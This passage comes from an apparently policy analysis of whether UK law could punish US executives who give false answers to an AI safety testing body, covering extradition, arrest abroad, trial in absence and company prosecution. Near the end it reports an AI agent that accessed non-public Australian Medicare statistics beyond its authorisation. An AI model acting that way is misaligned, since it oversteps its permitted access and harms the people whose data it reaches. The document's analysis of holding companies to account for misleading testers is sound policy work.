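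British judges faced a similar question when the United States sought to extradite Ian Norris, a former chief executive of the British carbon products company Morgan Crucible. American prosecutors accused him of fixing prices and of obstructing the investigation. As Mondaq notes, price-fixing was not a crime in the UK at the time of the alleged cartel. In 2008 the House of Lords therefore ruled out extradition for price-fixing, but not for obstruction, because obstructing a British criminal investigation in the same way would have been a crime. Prosecutors said Norris had helped to prepare a false account of meetings with competitors and had arranged for documents to disappear. Britain extradited him in March 2010, more than five years after the Americans first sought him. That July a jury convicted him of conspiring to obstruct justice but acquitted him of the other obstruction charges,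 and the judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

*Norris* shows that a cover-up can be extraditable even when the conduct it concealed isn't. But it doesn't bind an American judge, and it concerned a criminal investigation, not a routine model test.

The American law also requires the lie to be knowing and wilful. A charge that the vice-president was only reckless might therefore not support extradition, although American courts treat deliberately avoiding the truth as a form of knowledge. A nominated individual who was guilty only because she couldn't prove due diligence would have a very strong defence to extradition. If Parliament wants an offence that supports extradition, prosecutors must be able to charge a knowing lie separately from a reckless one.

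The vice-president wrote her reply in California, but this is a smaller difficulty. The treaty requires the US to extradite for conduct outside the UK if US law would punish the same conduct committed outside the US. American courts have applied the false statements law to lies told overseas to US officials. Even if a judge distinguished those cases from this one, the treaty would let the State Department agree to extradition.

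### Which offences are too minor?

The one-year minimum excludes most obstruction offences, including obstructing a safety inspector, a financial search under a warrant, or a CMA officer who has no warrant. It also excludes misleading the FCA in a routine return and ignoring a Serious Fraud Office notice. A civil penalty can't support extradition, whatever its size, and neither can an offence that only a company can commit.

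Lying to HSE, the CMA, an FCA investigator or Ofcom carries a maximum sentence of two years, which is enough for extradition. The offences in the Automated Vehicles Act also qualify, though a case without proof of knowledge would probably fail on dual criminality. Under the treaty, a person extradited for an extraditable offence can also be tried for a lesser one named in the same request, so a prosecutor could add a charge of obstruction to a charge of lying.

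### How many people does the US send to Britain?

The US extradited 69 people to the UK between 2003 and 2019, about four a year, and the UK extradited 182 people to the US, according to figures the Home Office gave Parliament. These figures are provisional and leave out Scotland, which handles its own cases. Between 2007 and November 2019, the US surrendered only 11 of its own nationals to the UK, according to the Home Office's *Extradition* (2019).

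Later figures show a similar rate. Birmingham Eastside, a local news site, found through a freedom of information request that the US had sent 87 people to the UK since January 2004 and received 242 from it. A US Justice Department official told the site that the US had refused one UK request under the current treaty, while the UK had refused over 20 US requests.

One refusal in more than 16 years is less encouraging than it looks, because the CPS makes a request only when it expects to succeed, and some requests fail without a formal refusal, for instance because nobody can find the suspect. From 2004 to 2013, the UK government's *extradition requests* lists between 62 and 66 British requests and 48 people handed over. The Home Office told Birmingham Eastside that the treaty had helped to convict terrorists, murderers, rapists and child sexual offenders. People have also been extradited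 for fraud, but neither the Home Office nor the Justice Department mentioned anyone extradited for lying to a regulator.

### The Secretary of State's decision

Even if the judge certified the vice-president as extraditable, the Secretary of State could refuse to surrender her. The US refused to extradite Anne Sacoolas, presumably the one case the Justice Department had in mind. Sacoolas, whose husband worked at an American intelligence base in Northamptonshire, was driving on the wrong side of the road in August 2019 when she hit and killed Harry Dunn, a 19-year-old motorcyclist. The US claimed diplomatic immunity for her and she flew home. The CPS charged her with causing death by dangerous driving, but Mike Pompeo, then Secretary of State, turned down the extradition request in January 2020. The State Department said granting it would make diplomatic immunity practically meaningless.

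A technology executive has no diplomatic immunity, so Pompeo's reason for refusing to extradite Sacoolas wouldn't apply. But the US refused even though Sacoolas was charged over a death, the request came from one of its closest allies, and Boris Johnson had raised the case with Trump personally. It would probably also refuse to extradite an executive over a false test score.

The vice-president could also claim that the request was politically motivated, perhaps because Britain wanted to punish an American company for outpacing it. Under the older treaty, a court could examine whether Britain was seeking someone because of their nationality or opinions. The 2003 treaty leaves political motive to the executive branch. The Congressional Research Service's *Extradition Between the United States and Great Britain* explains that the Senate insisted on a judge deciding whether an offence is itself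 political, such as treason, but lying to a tester plainly isn't. She would therefore have to make her claim to the US executive branch, which is the body most likely to sympathise with it.

It would be surprising if the Trump administration extradited an executive for misleading AISI about a new model, because in September 2026 the White House asked developers to keep their new models from AISI. That month Trump also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Associated Press, 2026). However, he was writing about regulation, not extradition, and his administration also wants to test frontier models itself.

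Ofcom's dispute with 4chan, an anonymous American message board with no UK office, gives some idea of how Americans might resist. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000, plus £100 a day, for ignoring a demand for information under the Online Safety Act. 4chan refused to pay and had already sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington, arguing that the demands violated Americans' right to free speech. The US government has raised similar objections. In December 2025 it barred five Europeans from the country for allegedly pressing American platforms to censor users. Two of the five were Britons who run groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation.

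Safety testing is easier to defend than regulation of online speech because a testing body would examine what a company's product can do, not tell people what they may say. The US tests models for the same purposes and punishes people who lie to its own agencies. Even in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), which struck down a law against falsely claiming military medals, the Supreme Court treated the federal false statements law as legitimate. Frontier developers also want British customers, whereas 4chan had little to lose by ignoring Ofcom. However, the White House withheld models from AISI on security grounds, and arguments that satisfy American free speech lawyers may not persuade the security officials.

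Suppose the vice-president's lie was deliberate, well documented and followed by a serious accident. A reasonable guess might be a 50% chance that the CPS makes a request, a 60% chance that an American judge then approves it, and a 30% chance that the US Secretary of State then agrees. Multiplied together, these give a 9% chance of extradition. For an ordinary lie with no accident, the chance would be close to zero.

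The third figure depends heavily on who is in office. If a future Secretary of State were 80% likely to agree, the overall chance would be 24%. Under the treaty, neither country can refuse extradition on the grounds that too much time has passed, so the CPS could wait for an administration more likely to agree, though the witnesses might be less useful by then.

### Arrest on a journey

American prosecutors were able to prosecute Oliver Schmidt, a German involved in Volkswagen's emissions fraud, because he went on holiday to the United States. Schmidt had run the company's environmental office in Michigan. In 2015 he gave American regulators false technical explanations for why Volkswagen's diesel cars polluted more on the road than in tests, and hid the software used to cheat the tests. The FBI arrested him at Miami airport in January 2017 on his way home to Germany. He pleaded guilty and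 was sentenced to seven years in prison.

Several of Schmidt's colleagues stayed in Germany, including Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's former chief executive, whom American prosecutors charged in 2018. Germany's constitution allows it to extradite its citizens only to EU countries and international courts, so the US could not try them. Schmidt's conduct was very close to misleading a tester of AI systems, and his sentence was far longer than the model offence would allow.

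British police could likewise arrest the vice-president at Heathrow, but they might not have to wait for her to visit Britain. A British court can issue a warrant to EU countries under the UK's trade agreement with the EU if the offence carries at least 12 months in prison, as the CPS explains. The country that arrests her must have an equivalent offence. Some EU states won't surrender their own nationals, but she is American. Extradition within the Commonwealth usually requires an offence that carries at least two years in both countries, and the model offence carries exactly two. Even without a trial, a charge in London could therefore penalise a senior executive at a global company by making it risky for her to attend a conference in Paris or open an office in Sydney.

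A foreign executive is more likely to be arrested abroad if she doesn't know about the charge. The UK government refuses to confirm or deny whether it has asked another country to arrest someone, but an investigation into a false test score is hard to keep secret from the company because the testing body would already have asked for the logs. The company's lawyers would then tell her not to travel abroad. The chance of an arrest might be one in three if she travels often and the investigation stays secret, but perhaps one in twenty once she knows about it.

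An arrest does not always lead to a conviction. French police detained Pavel Durov, head of the messaging service Telegram, at an airport near Paris in August 2024, partly over an alleged refusal to give the authorities information. A court released him on bail and later let him leave the country while the case continued. An American executive released on bail in London could go home and refuse to return, so a court would probably take her passport and demand a large sum as security.

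Arresting the head of a large developer would also be awkward for the government. Burnham wants the G20 to sign an agreement on AI at a summit Britain will host in November 2027. The CPS makes its decisions independently of ministers, but developers might send fewer people to such meetings if they thought their executives could be arrested there.

### Trial without the defendant

English courts can try defendants in their absence. In *R v Jones* (2002), the House of Lords upheld this power in the case of a robber who skipped bail before his trial, but said judges should use it with great care. Jones, however, had already appeared in court and entered a plea. A serious case normally reaches the Crown Court only after the defendant has appeared before magistrates, which the vice-president would never do.

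Magistrates can convict an absent defendant of a minor offence, as they did with David Lane, the site manager who obstructed HSE's inspectors. But serving a summons in California doesn't oblige anyone there to attend. A conviction would also achieve little, because American courts generally treat a conviction in the defendant's absence as an unproven accusation, so the British prosecutor would have to show probable cause again. There is almost no chance of a useful trial in absence unless the executive first appeared in court in England and then fled.

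Sacoolas eventually pleaded guilty in 2022 to causing death by careless driving, a less serious offence, appearing at the Old Bailey by video link from the US. The judge gave her an eight-month suspended sentence. An executive might accept a similar deal so that she could travel again, most likely if her company wanted to settle the matter and there was little chance of prison.

### Prosecuting the company

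A company can be tried in the Crown Court even if it sends no representative. Under the Criminal Justice Act 1925, the judge then enters a plea of not guilty for it. An American company with a registered UK branch has an address where a prosecutor can serve the papers. If the vice-president counts as a senior manager and knowingly signed the false answer, section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act makes the company guilty too, and the jury can decide this without her. Her false answer was received in London, so the exception for some conduct wholly abroad should not apply.

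Prosecuting the company is the most likely way to get a criminal conviction, with perhaps an even chance of success if the evidence is strong. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the US in 2017 and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine, while most of the executives charged remained in Germany. American courts don't enforce foreign criminal fines, but a developer with British customers, offices and bank accounts would find it hard not to pay. The main uncertainty is whether prosecutors can get the evidence from California. Trade is another, because ministers might worry about provoking Trump, who in August 2025 threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American technology companies.

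Prosecuting only the UK subsidiary is less promising. If the American parent received the notice and answered it, the subsidiary hasn't lied to anyone. The subsidiary could realistically be convicted only if the notice was addressed to it or its own senior managers took part in the lie.

A company conviction would still leave the vice-president herself unpunished, unless the company chose to dismiss her.

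### Managers in London

Google DeepMind is the frontier developer whose people are easiest to prosecute, because its headquarters and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, are in London. OpenAI opened a London office in 2023, its first outside the US, and employs researchers there. Its most prominent recruit there is George Osborne, a former chancellor, who joined in December 2025 to lead its work with governments. Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft also have AI staff in London, but xAI has no obvious equivalent.

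Apart from those at DeepMind, senior staff in London mostly run research teams, sales or government relations. They rarely decide what the company tells a tester about an unreleased model. If the vice-president in San Francisco sends the false score to the head of UK policy, who forwards it to the testing body in good faith, only the vice-president, who is still in San Francisco, has committed the model offence.

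Prosecutors would have a good chance against a London manager who knew the truth. They could arrest him, search his office and read his messages without asking the US for help. Such cases would be rare, though, because a company that planned to lie would have little reason to tell its London staff.

This would change if the law required developers to nominate an individual who lived in the UK. India already makes large social media companies appoint a compliance officer who lives there and can be prosecuted for some of the company's failures. Critics call such rules hostage-taking laws. In September 2021 Google and Apple removed an opposition voting app in Russia after the authorities reportedly threatened to prosecute their local staff. An American developer would make the comparison, with some justification if the nominee had no control over the company's answers to the testing body.

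A British law could avoid the worst of this by guaranteeing the nominee access to the raw test logs and punishing her only for a false or missing answer, never for releasing a model. A nominee in London would be quite likely to face trial if something went wrong, but a developer might appoint someone whom its engineers in San Francisco ignored. If the developer lied deliberately, the law could also punish the wrong person, because the nominee may not have known about the lie.

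### When American prosecutors might act

If the same false score also went to the US government's testers, the vice-president would probably have broken American law and could be tried in the US without extradition. British and American government testers have worked together before, for example on OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. Under joint tests with a single set of written questions, an executive who lied could therefore be prosecuted at home. American prosecutors would still have to choose to bring the case. They would be more likely to do so if the lie endangered Americans, and they could get the company's messages with an ordinary warrant.

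In May 2025 a German court convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers over the emissions fraud and sent two of them to prison. It took almost ten years, but they faced trial in Germany, which wouldn't have extradited them. If a foreign executive told a serious lie to both the US and UK governments, prosecution in the US seems perhaps two or three times as likely as extradition to Britain.

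### Would an executive come voluntarily?

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew from the US to Sydney to face an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October 2026. Sam Altman, the chief executive, declined to appear. In June, one of the company's AI agents had got into non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI found out in August but told the government only on 10 September, by emailing a publicly listed address. Kwon began by apologising and called the company's response "not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

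Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that Kwon came even though the Australian government was still considering whether the breach had broken the law. Two weeks earlier, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). So the possibility of charges against a company doesn't necessarily keep its executives away. But Kwon had reasons to travel that a defendant would not have. Nobody had accused him of a crime, OpenAI said the breach was accidental, and the company wanted to repair its relations with a government that was deciding how to regulate it.

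Kwon's appearance suggests that questioning people under threat of a penalty on their company will often reveal more than charging a person. He said two things that a lawyer would have advised a suspect not to say. He explained that OpenAI had waited because it wanted more facts, and he agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if the company hadn't sent the email.

Australia has since decided that it needs criminal law as well. Its government accepted a review's recommendations to create a regulator that can evaluate models and to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules. One possible offence is failing to prevent some kind of harm or wrongdoing, but the details are still open. HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* says companies that report incidents on time should get some protection, and that OpenAI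 isn't expected to face any penalty. The new offences will run into the same difficulty as British ones, because the executives of the companies they target live in the United States.
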